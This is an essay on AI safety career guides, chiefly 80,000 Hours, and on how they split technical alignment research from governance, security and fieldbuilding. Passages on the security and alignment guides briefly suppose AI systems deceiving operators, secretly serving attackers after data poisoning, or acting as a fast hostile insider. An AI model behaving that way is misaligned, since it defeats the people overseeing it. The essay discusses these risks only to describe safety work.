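The technical review covered research on how to design powerful AI systems that do what people want without unintended consequences. It gave the alignment problem as an example of a technical challenge, so the research it described was still close to Wiblin's 2017 definition. But it presented this research as another important way to limit the risks, alongside policy and strategy. The usual first step was a PhD at a good university in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI. Engineers, who build the systems that researchers need, could do without one. Readers who later decided that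 technical safety wasn't for them could use the PhD to move into AI policy.

In the policy review, the writers named three challenges that they called non-technical:

- sharing the benefits of powerful AI broadly, so that it doesn't harm humanity or concentrate power;
- keeping AI from making military competition worse;
- getting the groups that build AI to cooperate on developing and using safety features.

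The review considered work on these strategy and policy challenges as important as technical work, and more in need of people because it was more neglected. It estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 people did technical safety research full time, while only a handful worked on strategy or policy with the long term in mind. Strategy and policy work partly depends on technical work, since companies can only cooperate on using safety features that somebody has invented. But the first two challenges would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended.

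The requirements for policy work depended on the job. Government work suited people who could maintain many relationships and tolerate a slow bureaucracy, ideally US citizens. Policy research suited those who could get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject, and until recently a newcomer had needed to become one of the best 30 or so people in the field fairly quickly. The degree 80,000 Hours recommended most highly for a policy career was machine learning, for readers who could get into a top-ten computer science department. A strong mathematics student would therefore have received nearly the same initial advice from both reviews, and could have put off choosing between the two paths for several years.

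### The 2023 reviews

In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the general public interested in AI, 80,000 Hours published new reviews of technical research, governance, and jobs at AI companies. The technical and governance reviews were much longer than the old ones and no longer directly compared the importance of the two paths.

In its technical review, 80,000 Hours began with misalignment, arguing that the worst risks from AI arise "in large part" because systems could aim to do things that people don't want, including things that would end humanity's influence over the world. It considered technical ways of preventing such behaviour among the most promising ways to reduce the risk. Only about 300 people were working on them, and the writers thought progress was moderately likely, though they were very unsure. A useful solution would have to keep AI systems valuable enough to compete with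 less safe ones and continue to work as the systems improved. The writers concluded that, for someone with the right skills, this research "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do with your career".

The writers did distinguish alignment from the rest of technical safety. They defined the alignment problem as finding a technical way to prevent misalignment, and noted that misuse by governments and others could be an existential threat even without misalignment. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the current version of the review, also covers making systems hard to misuse, "control" (stopping a system from doing harm even if it is unsafe), and preventing bad outcomes when several AI systems that seem safe individually interact. Most of its argument for the career still rests on misalignment.

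The review divides the research into empirical and theoretical work, with a spectrum between them. Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models. They might devise and run a test for a dangerous behaviour, then try ways to remove that behaviour, which involves a lot of programming. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that don't exist yet. They look for properties that a safe system should have, then try to design algorithms with those properties or ways of checking for them. Many spend much of their time proving theorems. There are fewer jobs in theory. In both kinds of work, 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who choose the projects and manage a team, from contributors, who carry out the research. It thinks leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than the kind of research or the role.

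The entry tests are unusually specific:

| Role | Rough test of fit |
|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, or can add a complex feature to a major machine learning library in a few weeks |
| Theoretical researcher | Could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science |
| Research lead | Has a PhD, or could get one; a top-20 machine learning programme would probably expect a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference |

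The tests for contributors came from people who hire at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was one of the few employers of theorists, was willing to take people with no research background. It looked for people who were creative, had experience with algorithms or proofs, knew mathematics and computer science broadly, and had thought about alignment for a long time. 80,000 Hours also tells complete beginners that they can write their first useful program in under 20 minutes, and that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

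Still, most readers would fail these tests, just after reading that this research could be the most valuable thing anyone does with a career. Under the downsides of the path, 80,000 Hours notes that technical research "is not the only way" to reduce the risks and that people who would fit something else better should probably do that, but it doesn't recommend governance to them as an equally good choice. The current version mentions governance as a possible later move for researchers who find technical progress too hard, because policy organisations value technical training and few of their staff have it.

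Cody Fenwick's governance review refers to the other path far more often. In Fenwick's 2023 review, the reader first learns that 80,000 Hours encourages technical research and engineering, and then that "a range of strategies" will probably be needed, including government policy and rules inside companies. Fenwick lists several aims for governance:

- preventing the release of systems that pose a direct threat of catastrophe;
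- limiting the effect of AI on other dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons;
- bringing AI into society and the economy to everyone's advantage;
- reducing the risk of an arms race between countries or companies;
- giving the builders of the most advanced models reasons to cooperate and care about safety;
- slowing development down if it outpaces people's ability to keep systems safe.

Some of these aims, such as slowing down and rewarding caution, support alignment, while others, such as sharing the economic gains, have little to do with it. Fenwick also reverses the usual relationship between the paths, suggesting that technical safety and information security "may play a significant role in an effective governance agenda", and advises anyone serious about governance to become familiar with both.

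Auditors, for example, could use technical skills to enforce rules. In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before their release, with the companies' consent. Fenwick expected that the law might one day require such tests, and reported that the centre also hoped to develop ways to determine which models were properly aligned.

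Fenwick sorted governance work into six types: government, policy research, work inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, auditing, and international coordination. The review has no equivalent of the technical tests. Fenwick advised people early in their careers to build "career capital" (skills, contacts, judgement and credentials they could use when an opportunity came) rather than aim for one particular job. They could try independent policy research for about a month, but should hesitate to continue much longer without funding or very encouraging feedback. There was "no roadmap", few of the field's ideas had become proposals a government could adopt, and several experts had warned that much governance research might turn out to be useless.

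The difference in tone could easily have affected what people learned. Someone who read only the governance review would have learned that technical research was an important part of reducing the risk, while someone who read only the technical review would have seen governance presented as an alternative or a later step and learned little about its purpose. The technical review also ended with tasks that readers could start the same day, while the governance review left them to work out how to enter a field that was still not clearly defined.

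### August 2024: governance moves above technical research

80,000 Hours ranked technical safety research first on its list of high-impact career paths and AI governance second until August 2024, when it swapped them. It gave nine reasons for the change, most of which concerned opportunities rather than the nature of the risk.

The number of governance vacancies had grown especially fast, and governments seemed more ready to act than a few years before. It had also become clearer that policy staff inside the main AI organisations could affect how the technology developed. Many experts were increasingly excited about technical governance. 80,000 Hours knew of many people with strong technical records who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there.

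Governance was also still less developed than technical research, so by the neglectedness argument each newcomer was more valuable there. The AI industry had begun to resist laws meant to reduce the risks, so sensible policies might need more advocates. The announcement came the same week California's legislature passed SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision.

The other three reasons were about what governance can do:

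- **A wider range of risks.** Misalignment was one danger among several. Governance would also be needed against catastrophic misuse, lasting totalitarian rule and the possible suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that these other risks made up most of the possible bad outcomes.
- **More time.** As competition grew fiercer, people might have to make strategic decisions about AI development to give researchers longer to work on safety.
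- **Consistent use.** As noted earlier, technical breakthroughs would probably need rules to make developers use them.

Only the wider range of risks gives governance a purpose quite separate from alignment. Someone who thought alignment was the whole problem could still accept the other reasons. The need for time and the need for consistent use make governance necessary for technical research to succeed, and the reasons about vacancies, talent and industry resistance concern marginal value rather than importance.

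Even so, the claim about other risks differed greatly from the older advice. Wiblin's 2017 profile centred on the control problem, whereas 80,000 Hours now said that misalignment might be the smaller part of the danger.

The announcement added that technical research remained "extremely valuable" and would "easily be many people's best option" if they were good at it, and that the boundary between the fields was blurry, so some work could belong to either. People who followed the guides' advice on personal fit would seldom have changed careers because two adjacent paths swapped places in the ranking. The swap is more likely to have affected people who could do either kind of work, or who had assumed from the old order that governance was for people who weren't good enough at mathematics.

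Policy had also changed. When 80,000 Hours first recommended governance careers, there were very few jobs on the most important problems, and the work was largely studying half-formed ideas. By August 2024, the United States had restricted exports of AI chips and issued an executive order on AI, the European Union had passed its AI Act, and governments had held international summits. The field's open questions included whether companies should have to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that a model is safe, before deploying it.

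### From two paths to many

In mid-2025 the website's archive still contained an older classification. 80,000 Hours filed technical research, long-term AI policy and China-related work under "top-recommended careers". It filed expertise in AI hardware, information security and non-technical jobs at leading AI labs under "sometimes-recommended careers". By June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed eight AI-focused paths together in its menu. They appear here in the same order, along with the paths that it called "key bottlenecks" on a separate page:

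| Path in the June 2026 menu | Purpose of the work | Key bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and policy | Developing rules for AI and putting them into practice | Technical governance only |
| AI safety technical research | Developing techniques that make AI safe | No |
| AI safety fieldbuilding | Getting more people to work on AI risk | Yes |
| AI security | Protecting systems and preventing theft of models | No |
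| AI hardware | Influencing how the world uses chips and computing power | No |
| China-related AI safety and governance | Working on AI in or in relation to China | No |
| Macrostrategy research | Studying how AI will change the world and what to do first | No |
| AI safety advocacy | Persuading decision-makers to act | No |

The menu kept the 2024 order for its first two items, but 80,000 Hours' separate page, *Top career paths*, did not rank them. It listed 24 paths, including several unrelated to AI. Six came first, labelled "Key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations, and technical governance. The rest followed in alphabetical order, apart from a few whose pages were not ready, which is why technical safety research appeared between AI safety advocacy and China-related work.

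80,000 Hours doesn't define "key bottleneck" on that page, but "bottleneck" suggests a shortage that holds up other work. However important technical research was, it might not have received the label because enough people wanted to do it. At the top of the page, 80,000 Hours tells readers to start with a broad list and then choose by fit, since any of the paths could let someone make a big contribution.

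The eight AI paths are different kinds of category. Hardware is a subject, China is a place, and fieldbuilding is an activity that can support any of the others. Someone at a think tank concerned with China who studies how to verify the use of chips could claim to be on four of the paths at once. The longer list made it harder to think of governance as everything except technical research, but it also drew attention away from the old question of how the two main paths relate.

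#### Three kinds of governance

In 2026, 80,000 Hours split its "AI governance and policy" item into separate pages on technical governance, policy research and work in the US government, each with its own entry test. All three pages were listed as "coming soon" in June and published later that year.

80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* opens with export controls. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of chips above a certain level of performance. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design, with one specification changed just enough to stay under the limit. Politicians had agreed on what they wanted, but the rule failed because of a technical detail. Other policies can fail the same way, for instance if nobody knows what a safety test can and can't establish about a model.

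80,000 Hours divides technical problems in a way that the early guides did not. Some concern how developers build AI models, and others concern which rules to have and how to enforce them. Someone good at mathematics could work on either. The second kind often requires less technical expertise. In Washington, a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning may be enough for someone's knowledge to be highly valued. In this work, being able to explain a chip or a test to a politician's staff often matters more than doing leading research. The pay is significantly lower than in industry, and a job with "technical" in its title may consist mostly of writing and meetings.

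Policy research takes longer to have an effect. The main example in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Its researchers began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, and had expertise to offer Congress when interest grew. 80,000 Hours considers previous research experience the most important qualification. It repeats its 2023 warning that much of this work may prove useless, explaining that even after a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a particular piece of research made a difference or whether the policy did any good.

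The third page, *AI policy in the US government*, is about turning ideas into rules. It describes implementation as "often a bigger bottleneck" than finding good ideas, and uses the opioid epidemic to explain why. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly dealt with prescriptions. Illegally produced fentanyl was driving the deaths, which kept rising through 2022. AI risks will change too, so officials will have to adapt rules that once seemed sensible.

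Most federal jobs require US citizenship and living in or near Washington, and many are closed to people with ties to the wrong political party. The ability to build trust matters as much as knowledge of AI. 80,000 Hours also considers these jobs more likely than most governance work to cause accidental harm, because government policies have large effects and are hard to reverse. For example, someone might tie AI safety to one political camp, or give the public the false impression that officials have the risks under control.

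#### Security and fieldbuilding

80,000 Hours' *AI security*, from mid-2026, blurs the boundary between technical work and governance the most. It argues that most of the worst outcomes begin with a security failure, and it divides the work by what each part protects against.

Some security work protects AI systems from outsiders, who might steal a model or corrupt its training data so that it secretly serves them. Security engineers can also protect people from the AI system itself by limiting what it is able to do. A misaligned system inside a company could behave like a hostile employee, but might have wider access and act faster than anyone could intervene. The rest of the work supports rules and treaties. If two countries agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would need a way to check where the other's chips were and what they were being used for.

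In its review of computer security careers, 80,000 Hours adds that even "secure, aligned AI" could become the focus of an arms race or help whoever controls it to seize power, so alignment would not be enough. It also reverses the entry test for the technical path, saying that people with professional security experience can learn what they need about AI on the job, whereas AI specialists would take too long to learn security.

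Of the career paths, fieldbuilding has the strongest case for drawing people away from the others. 80,000 Hours' *Narrations* podcast introduces its review of fieldbuilding by noting that most people who think of AI safety work "picture research and policy". Gertler's *AI safety fieldbuilding* (April 2026) argues that, because of this perception, too few people work on recruiting, training and connecting everyone else. Leaders of organisations across the field broadly agreed that many people in direct roles, technical or not, should switch to fieldbuilding. Two of those organisations estimated that programmes would train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, but only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. Another received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run it.

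Gertler supports the case with a calculation about BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now had full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those workers 10% more likely to join, a team of seven would have added the equivalent of about 100 careers.

The 10% figure is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The count of jobs must also be fairly generous, since the same review puts the number of people working full time on AI risk in 2025 at "over a thousand", which would leave few jobs for people who hadn't taken a BlueDot course. 80,000 Hours also lists itself as a fieldbuilding organisation, so it is naturally sympathetic to this line of work. The reports of failed hiring are better evidence of a shortage than the calculation.

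Compared side by side, the newer reviews ask for very different things:

| Path | What matters most for getting in |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research | A quantitative background and programming; usually a PhD to lead research |
| Technical governance | A quantitative background, often at a lower level, and clear explanation |
| Policy and strategy research | Previous research experience |
| US government | Usually citizenship, plus political and relationship-building skills |
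| Security | Professional experience in information security |
| Fieldbuilding | No particular credentials; commitment, versatility and people skills |

This table probably matches how readers sort themselves better than any ranking does. Mathematical ability is the main test in only the first two rows, so a reader who fails it still has several other paths.

#### The list in late 2026

80,000 Hours continued to add reviews after June. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published in the summer, argues that funding for AI safety is growing faster than the number of people able to decide how to spend it, so much of the new money could take years to reach anyone. *AI safety in national security*, published in November, recommends work on military and intelligence uses of AI but warns that people in these jobs could lend legitimacy to dangerous uses.

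By then 80,000 Hours had changed the menu again, replacing the list of eight paths with a single link to its career reviews and adding an "AI advisor", so visitors no longer saw governance above technical research on every page. 80,000 Hours last ranked the two explicitly in 2024. The technical review had become one of the older pages, last updated in August 2024 according to 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive*. It still uses a 2022 workforce estimate and a 2020 salary figure.

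Expectations about timing had changed far more. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought a PhD of four to six years could still make sense, because students can do useful research along the way and good fit probably matters more than speed. In 2026 it published advice from Matt Beard, one of its career advisers, on getting into AI safety in three months. Late that year, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours argued that 2027 could be the last year most people could make a difference, and urged readers to apply for several jobs before Christmas.

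A reader with three months has to rely mostly on skills they already have. An experienced lawyer, security engineer or manager would gain little from learning that technical research ranks first or second, because they couldn't retrain for it in time. Urgency may therefore explain why the advice covers so many paths as much as any change of view about alignment does. But in the May 2026 interview with Benjamin Todd, Qureshi also says in summary that AI risk is "not just 'the alignment challenge'" and does not call only for technical researchers.

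### Jobs at AI companies

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people on almost every path. 80,000 Hours reviews jobs at these companies separately because the kind of work someone would do there isn't enough to determine whether joining would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

Arden Koehler's *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which 80,000 Hours substantially updated in August 2024, gives the verdict "it's complicated". Koehler and the 80,000 Hours team drew on three surveys of people they regarded as experts, who disagreed even when they had similar views of the risks. The jobs they consider most promising are in technical safety, governance research, the design of company rules for releasing models safely, and security. They think some of these are among the highest-impact jobs anywhere.

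One argument for working at an AI company is that safety researchers there can study stronger models with more computing power than outsiders have, and people who write its safety policies can talk to those who will have to follow them. A responsible company could also improve the whole industry. After Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, which ties its precautions to the capabilities of its models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. People who later leave will also have learned a great deal about AI and met many of those who shape it.

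The main argument against working at these companies is that they are trying to build the systems that 80,000 Hours fears. The "overwhelming majority" of their jobs, including those in marketing and fundraising, probably speed this up and leave less time to prepare. As a rule of thumb, Koehler and the team suggest avoiding work whose primary effect is to accelerate progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely.

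They allow exceptions. Faster progress now might prevent a more sudden jump later, when far more computing power is available, and an unusually careful company might do good by staying ahead of reckless ones. But they reject the excuse that someone else would take the job anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the work best, so a new employee in a harmful job probably does more harm than the runner-up would have.

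Alignment research has this problem too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, has made models easier to control, but it has also made them more useful and so has arguably sped up the whole field. Koehler and the team guess that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but they say it is very controversial which research does so. So even someone who believes alignment is the main task cannot assume that every job on an alignment team would help.

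People who work for an AI company may also come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, or stay too long because the pay is good. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. A government or independent testing organisation might later hesitate to hire someone who still owned shares in an AI company.

80,000 Hours became a little more cautious between the two versions of its review. In the summary of the original, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, it wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risks from AI. In the 2024 version, it changed this to "some roles" and said that there were many more good alternatives than there used to be, in government institutes, nonprofits and universities.

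By autumn 2026, Wiblin was arguing that being "a pain in the ass" for AI companies is a legitimate and underrated career path. He wanted more employees to object openly when their company behaved badly, and more investigators, subject experts and campaigners to put pressure on it from outside. A technical researcher inside a company or a journalist outside it could do this without working on alignment.

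## How other career guides divide the work

Richard Ngo and Holden Karnofsky have also given advice on these careers, separately from 80,000 Hours. The *AI safety* wiki page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, mentions their advice. Both wrote it in 2023, when Ngo was a researcher at OpenAI and Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. They agreed that people should look for work that suits them, but they divided the work differently and meant slightly different things by "alignment".

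### Whether governance is a single category

Ngo kept the two-way split. After some general advice, he wrote one section on alignment research and one on governance work. He named operations, fieldbuilding, politics and communications as other ways to help, but said little more about them. The order of the two sections probably doesn't mean much, because he thought the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one mattered more than the other differences between most pairs of jobs in the field.

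Karnofsky's table of jobs has eight rows, and none of them is called governance:

| Job in Karnofsky's table | Whom he thought it suited |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering on AI safety | People with technical ability, not necessarily in AI |
| Information security | Security experts, or people willing to start in junior roles |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Generalists, with major pros and cons |
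| Government, and think tanks that advise it | Generalists, though it would probably take them a long time to have an impact |
| Politics | Generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | People with a strong record of predictions, who can do it part-time |
| "Meta" careers, such as helping others find useful jobs | Mostly generalists |
| Jobs with little guidance | People who read the description and recognise themselves at once |

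The work that 80,000 Hours calls governance is spread over several of these rows. For example, advising a government and working on a political campaign are different kinds of job. Karnofsky put writing safety standards for AI companies among the jobs with little guidance, because a newcomer in 2023 was unlikely to find anyone to teach them. They would have had to work out for themselves what evidence would show that a system had become dangerous, and what a company should then have to demonstrate before using it.

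The column on skills reflects an older idea of Karnofsky's. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an 80,000 Hours interview from 2021, he said that career paths tend to lead to a particular endpoint, such as a certain role at a certain kind of organisation. He thought most people's best guess about where they would be in ten years was wrong, so it made more sense to build aptitudes, or skills they could use in many jobs. He admitted that the distinction between paths and aptitudes was fuzzy and that some aptitudes, such as academic work, were really paths.

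Karnofsky had also changed, or at least widened, his view of what policy was for. In 2016 he had matched policy work with the risk of misuse. In 2023 he listed four ways to reduce the risks: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful AI companies that take unusual care, and strong security. By then he saw policy partly as a way to advance alignment, because he hoped standards would change companies' incentives so that they had to make progress on alignment and security to make a profit.

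Karnofsky put alignment research first among his four ways to reduce the risks and safety research first among his jobs. But he thought it plausible that one more good person would currently help as much in security as in alignment, and he warned that even well-behaved AI systems could cause disaster in the wrong hands. In 2024, 80,000 Hours gave similar reasons for moving governance above technical research.

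His advice on other jobs at AI companies was more hesitant. He called the view that such jobs do more harm than good "a pretty reasonable take", yet he listed a careful and successful AI company as one of his four hopes. He disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic, which gave readers some reason to treat that hope with caution.

Half of the eight rows were open to generalists, and a year later their prospects had improved. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (January 2024), Karnofsky wrote that a good number of promising jobs now suited people who knew little about AI risk, or even about AI. These jobs were at well-developed organisations, unlike many of the openings a couple of years before.

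Ngo advised readers without technical training who wanted to do governance research to pick one topic and try to become the world expert on how it applies to advanced AI. He thought someone with no background in the field could plausibly write something new and useful within six months. For work on company practices, he wanted people who knew how to get things done inside a large organisation, a skill he thought most effective altruists lacked.

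One reader, who had learned FORTRAN at college and taken an online Python course, asked how anyone could have both the organisational skill and the coding ability that Ngo recommended. Ngo answered that the organisational skill mattered more for influencing companies, while coding mattered more for alignment research. So in practice, his two branches also divided people by the skills they already had.

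### What each guide calls alignment

Ngo called the whole technical branch "alignment research". He considered three lines of work most promising: getting AI models to help people judge the work of other models, finding out how neural networks function internally, and building formal theories of advanced AI. He considered three others less central: evaluation, the search for inputs that would make a misaligned system misbehave, and the study of how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. He defined evaluation as measuring how dangerous or misaligned a model is, but noted that most people were measuring dangerous capabilities because misalignment was so hard to test for.

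Karnofsky preferred a narrower meaning of "alignment research". He thought finding out how dangerous AI systems might become was a different task from making them safer, and complained that people used the term for both. He also wanted to keep work against misuse separate, since a model that refuses to help build a weapon might still deceive its operators. But in a footnote he told readers they could mostly treat "aligned" and "safe" as interchangeable, which would remove much of the distinction he had just drawn.

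The boundary is also unclear on the governance side. Ngo listed 24 topics on which he wished governance had a world expert. Eight concern computing power, such as how to track AI chips around the world. Eight concern security, such as whether a data centre's operators would notice an unauthorised copy of a model running there. He described only the remaining eight as less technical, so about two-thirds of his governance topics require a fair amount of technical knowledge. Ngo counts security work as part of governance, whereas Karnofsky's table lists it in a separate row.

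Some of Ngo's readers disagreed with dividing the work into two branches. One suggested a third, for raising public awareness of the dangers, because governments would not adopt ideas such as tracking chips without public support. Ngo replied that good concrete proposals were scarcer than public support, which would grow by itself as companies released more powerful systems. Another objected that "governance research" sounded like literary work, although designing institutions that include both people and AI systems would take a lot of hard science. This reader proposed a grid of 24 cells, covering four stages in the life of six kinds of system, from a single AI model to all of civilisation.

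A guide devoted to one path can avoid this problem. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) is for people who already know the arguments for working on alignment and are considering doing it directly. Near the beginning, Rogers-Smith says that technical alignment might not be their best choice, and that they could do a lot to reduce existential risk in strategy, governance, policy or security.

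80,000 Hours drew on the guide for its own technical review and thanked Rogers-Smith for his help. It used the broader term "AI safety" in the review's title instead of "AI alignment". It still used the older term in the review when telling readers with a very strong background in mathematics that they would probably suit "theoretical alignment research".

AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that volunteers help to write, is the clearest example of using "alignment" to mean the whole field. In 2023 its contributors added a set of answers for people who had seen AI risk in the news and wanted to help. Seehrich explained in *AISafety.info “How can I help?” FAQ* that other sources of advice, including 80,000 Hours, were getting overwhelmed. The questions cover many kinds of work, but most are phrased in terms of helping with alignment. One is about how to do "organizational or operations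 work around AI alignment", and another is about how to use a background in the social sciences to help with alignment.

The site's *How can I build a career in AI alignment?* groups these answers into five kinds of work, along with advice on how to prepare:

- the theory of how to align an AI system;
- engineering that advances alignment;
- coordination to avoid existential risk from AI;
- advocacy and outreach;
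- support for research and other efforts.

Only theory and engineering are alignment in the narrow sense, but all five appear under the question of how to build a career in alignment. A newcomer might wrongly conclude that alignment includes almost everything useful, or that coordination and outreach matter only because they help researchers.

The advice on policy was also thinner. *How can I work on AI policy?* said that a more detailed answer was still in progress and meanwhile offered a list of links to outside advice, with 80,000 Hours at the top and Ngo's post further down.

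A draft careers page for AISafety.info instead lists three major paths: alignment research, governance and fieldbuilding. According to the draft, people first have to solve the technical challenge of alignment, and then cooperate around the world to deploy the solution carefully. Governance complements technical solutions by keeping development cautious and making sure that everyone uses those solutions. Fieldbuilding is for readers who don't like or aren't suited to the other two paths. The draft also puts information security and AI hardware under fieldbuilding, which suggests that three categories were too few.

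The page is a draft, so it shows how some volunteers thought about the field rather than what many newcomers read. Still, it comes closer than the guides by Karnofsky and Ngo to treating alignment as the main task and the other jobs as support for it.

### Sorting by problem, by skill and by employer

Where a guide has readers start can matter as much as its categories. AISafety.info sorts careers by which part of the problem the reader wants to help solve. Karnofsky's table makes it easy to start from skills. Other guides start from the employer, and a reader can get quite far in those without forming any view of alignment.

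Unlike guides devoted to AI, Probably Good, a general careers organisation, starts with the choice among causes. Readers make that choice before the relationship between alignment and governance becomes relevant, and they may reasonably choose a cause that has nothing to do with AI. In *Introducing Probably Good*, its founders, who post as omernevo and sella, wrote that they had long felt a need for an organisation less committed than 80,000 Hours to particular causes. They wanted to offer another way into effective altruism for people who didn't fit 80,000 Hours' priorities. An April 2025 post listed on the EA Forum's *Probably Good* page announces new overviews of several cause areas, "from biosecurity to mental health".

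AISafety.com, a directory of resources for people who want to work on AI safety, lets visitors to its *Jobs* page filter vacancies by skill set, experience, type of role and location. According to the page's introduction, many roles don't require technical skills.

A March 2026 preview of the page listed the skill sets as research, software engineering, engineering, data, information security, policy, legal, strategy, management, operations, outreach, finance and "other". None was called alignment, safety or governance. The directory's staff tagged an alignment data scientist job at AE Studio with data, software engineering and research, the kinds of labels they might also have used for a job in vaccine development. These labels help people who know their skills but haven't decided what AI risk consists of, but they don't help anyone work out whether a particular research job would reduce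 the risk.

Anyone who sorts vacancies by subject has to make that judgement for each one. The creator of AI Safety Careers, a newer job board, wrote in *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs* that it was often unclear which roles were really about safety or governance and which were ordinary machine learning jobs, and that classification was the part of the project they felt least sure about. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* avoids some of this trouble by using a single category, "AI safety & policy", which includes a software job building tools for safety researchers, though that job has no obvious connection with policy.

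Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, sorts jobs mainly by employer. Horizon is a nonprofit that runs fellowships in US technology policy. *Policy Resources*, a guide for people in effective altruism, describes the website's detailed guides to Congress, think tanks and individual federal agencies, such as the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and State. Horizon has also turned some of the guides into a 27-episode podcast, *US Federal Agency Profiles*. Each profile covers what an agency does, which of its offices deal with new technology, and how to get a job there.

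The careers office at Washington University in St Louis says in *Science Technology Policy* that Horizon's website covers AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity, nuclear security and space. Horizon has no need to divide technical work from governance, because almost everyone who uses the site wants a policy job. Its readers have to choose between working for a member of Congress and working for an agency, which are quite different jobs even when both involve the same AI bill.

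| Guide | Sorts mainly by | Categories | What comes first | Place of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2023 | Role and the skills it needs | Eight | Safety research and engineering | One of four ways to reduce the risks |
| Ngo, 2023 | Kind of work | Two | Alignment research | Name of the technical branch |
| Rogers-Smith, 2022 | Covers one path only | One | Technical alignment | Subject of the guide, with other paths mentioned |
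| *How can I build a career in AI alignment?* | Part of the problem | Five, plus preparation | Theory of alignment | Name for the whole field |
| Draft careers page for AISafety.info | Kind of work | Three | Alignment research | The task to solve first |
| *Jobs* on AISafety.com, 2026 | Skill | Thirteen, including "other" | No ranking of skills | No category of its own |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Employer, then policy area | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Depends on the employer | No category of its own |
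| Probably Good | Problem | Several causes | Depends on the reader | Relevant only after a reader chooses AI |

### Where a lawyer would end up

Karnofsky's table has no row for law, so an American lawyer who has never written a program and wants to work on AI risk would have four rows for generalists to choose from: government and think tanks, politics, non-technical jobs at AI companies, and "meta" careers. Karnofsky also leaves it to the lawyer to judge whether working for an AI company does more good than harm.

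Ngo would send the same lawyer towards governance research, and a lawyer could start on several of his less technical topics. He wanted experts on which part of the US government would best regulate the training of large models, what powers the government has to audit technology companies, and how to close gaps in export controls on China. The lawyer could choose one, read about it for a few months and publish a proposal. For a job in government, Ngo suggested a short master's degree or a policy fellowship, but said this was not his area of expertise.

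The draft for AISafety.info lists law among the backgrounds that suit governance. The lawyer's next steps would be to spend about an hour on 80,000 Hours' governance review, then book calls with advisers at 80,000 Hours and AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that directs people to resources and communities. Rogers-Smith would almost immediately point them away from his own subject and towards governance and policy.

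On AISafety.com, a lawyer would naturally choose the "legal" filter, and in March 2026 this would have worked badly. The recent posts with that tag included:

- deputy general counsel at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products;
- a clerkship at the Animal Legal Defense Fund;
- an investigator in consumer protection at California's Department of Justice;
- an operations job at Pour Demain, a European think tank.

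The preview contained many jobs unrelated to AI, which the live site may have hidden. But the filter would also have missed jobs that a lawyer might want. The directory listed a New York State job as deputy director for responsible AI safety under policy and management, and a Center for Democracy and Technology fellowship in AI governance under research and policy. The lawyer would have found both by choosing "policy", if they already knew they wanted policy work.

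Horizon's website would probably be the most useful once the lawyer had decided on a policy career. The director of an effective altruism group in Washington commonly recommends its guides to internships, fellowships and testing one's fit for policy, according to *Additional resources on US policy careers*. The lawyer could compare agencies and look for a fellowship that would place them in one. The site would help them much less in choosing between policy and research, and its profiles of American agencies would be of little use to a lawyer who wanted to work for another country's government.

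At Probably Good, the same lawyer would first consider whether AI was the right cause for them. AISafety.com recommends the organisation on its *Advisors* page and describes it as helping people brainstorm career paths, compare options and plan next steps. None of these guides would advise the lawyer to retrain as an alignment researcher. They disagree about where alignment belongs, but this would affect the lawyer's beliefs about the job more than their choice of job.

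### How far the guides borrow from one another

Others besides 80,000 Hours separate technical work from governance. Ngo did, and the course provider BlueDot Impact has published separate career pages for each. One, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Working in technical AI Safety*, covers "technical AI safety and alignment" together, and another, *US AI policy careers*, covers government work. On its homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, AISafety.com recommends BlueDot's introductory course as the standard one and notes that it has technical and governance tracks. Someone could therefore encounter the split in a course before reading a career guide.

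The split isn't universal either. Karnofsky didn't use a governance category, and AISafety.com and Horizon sort jobs in ways that don't require the division. The split appears most often where a guide explains what people could do about AI risk, and least often where someone has to categorize actual vacancies. This is a small collection of guides, nearly all by people in or close to the same movement, so it can show that other arrangements are workable but not how common they are.

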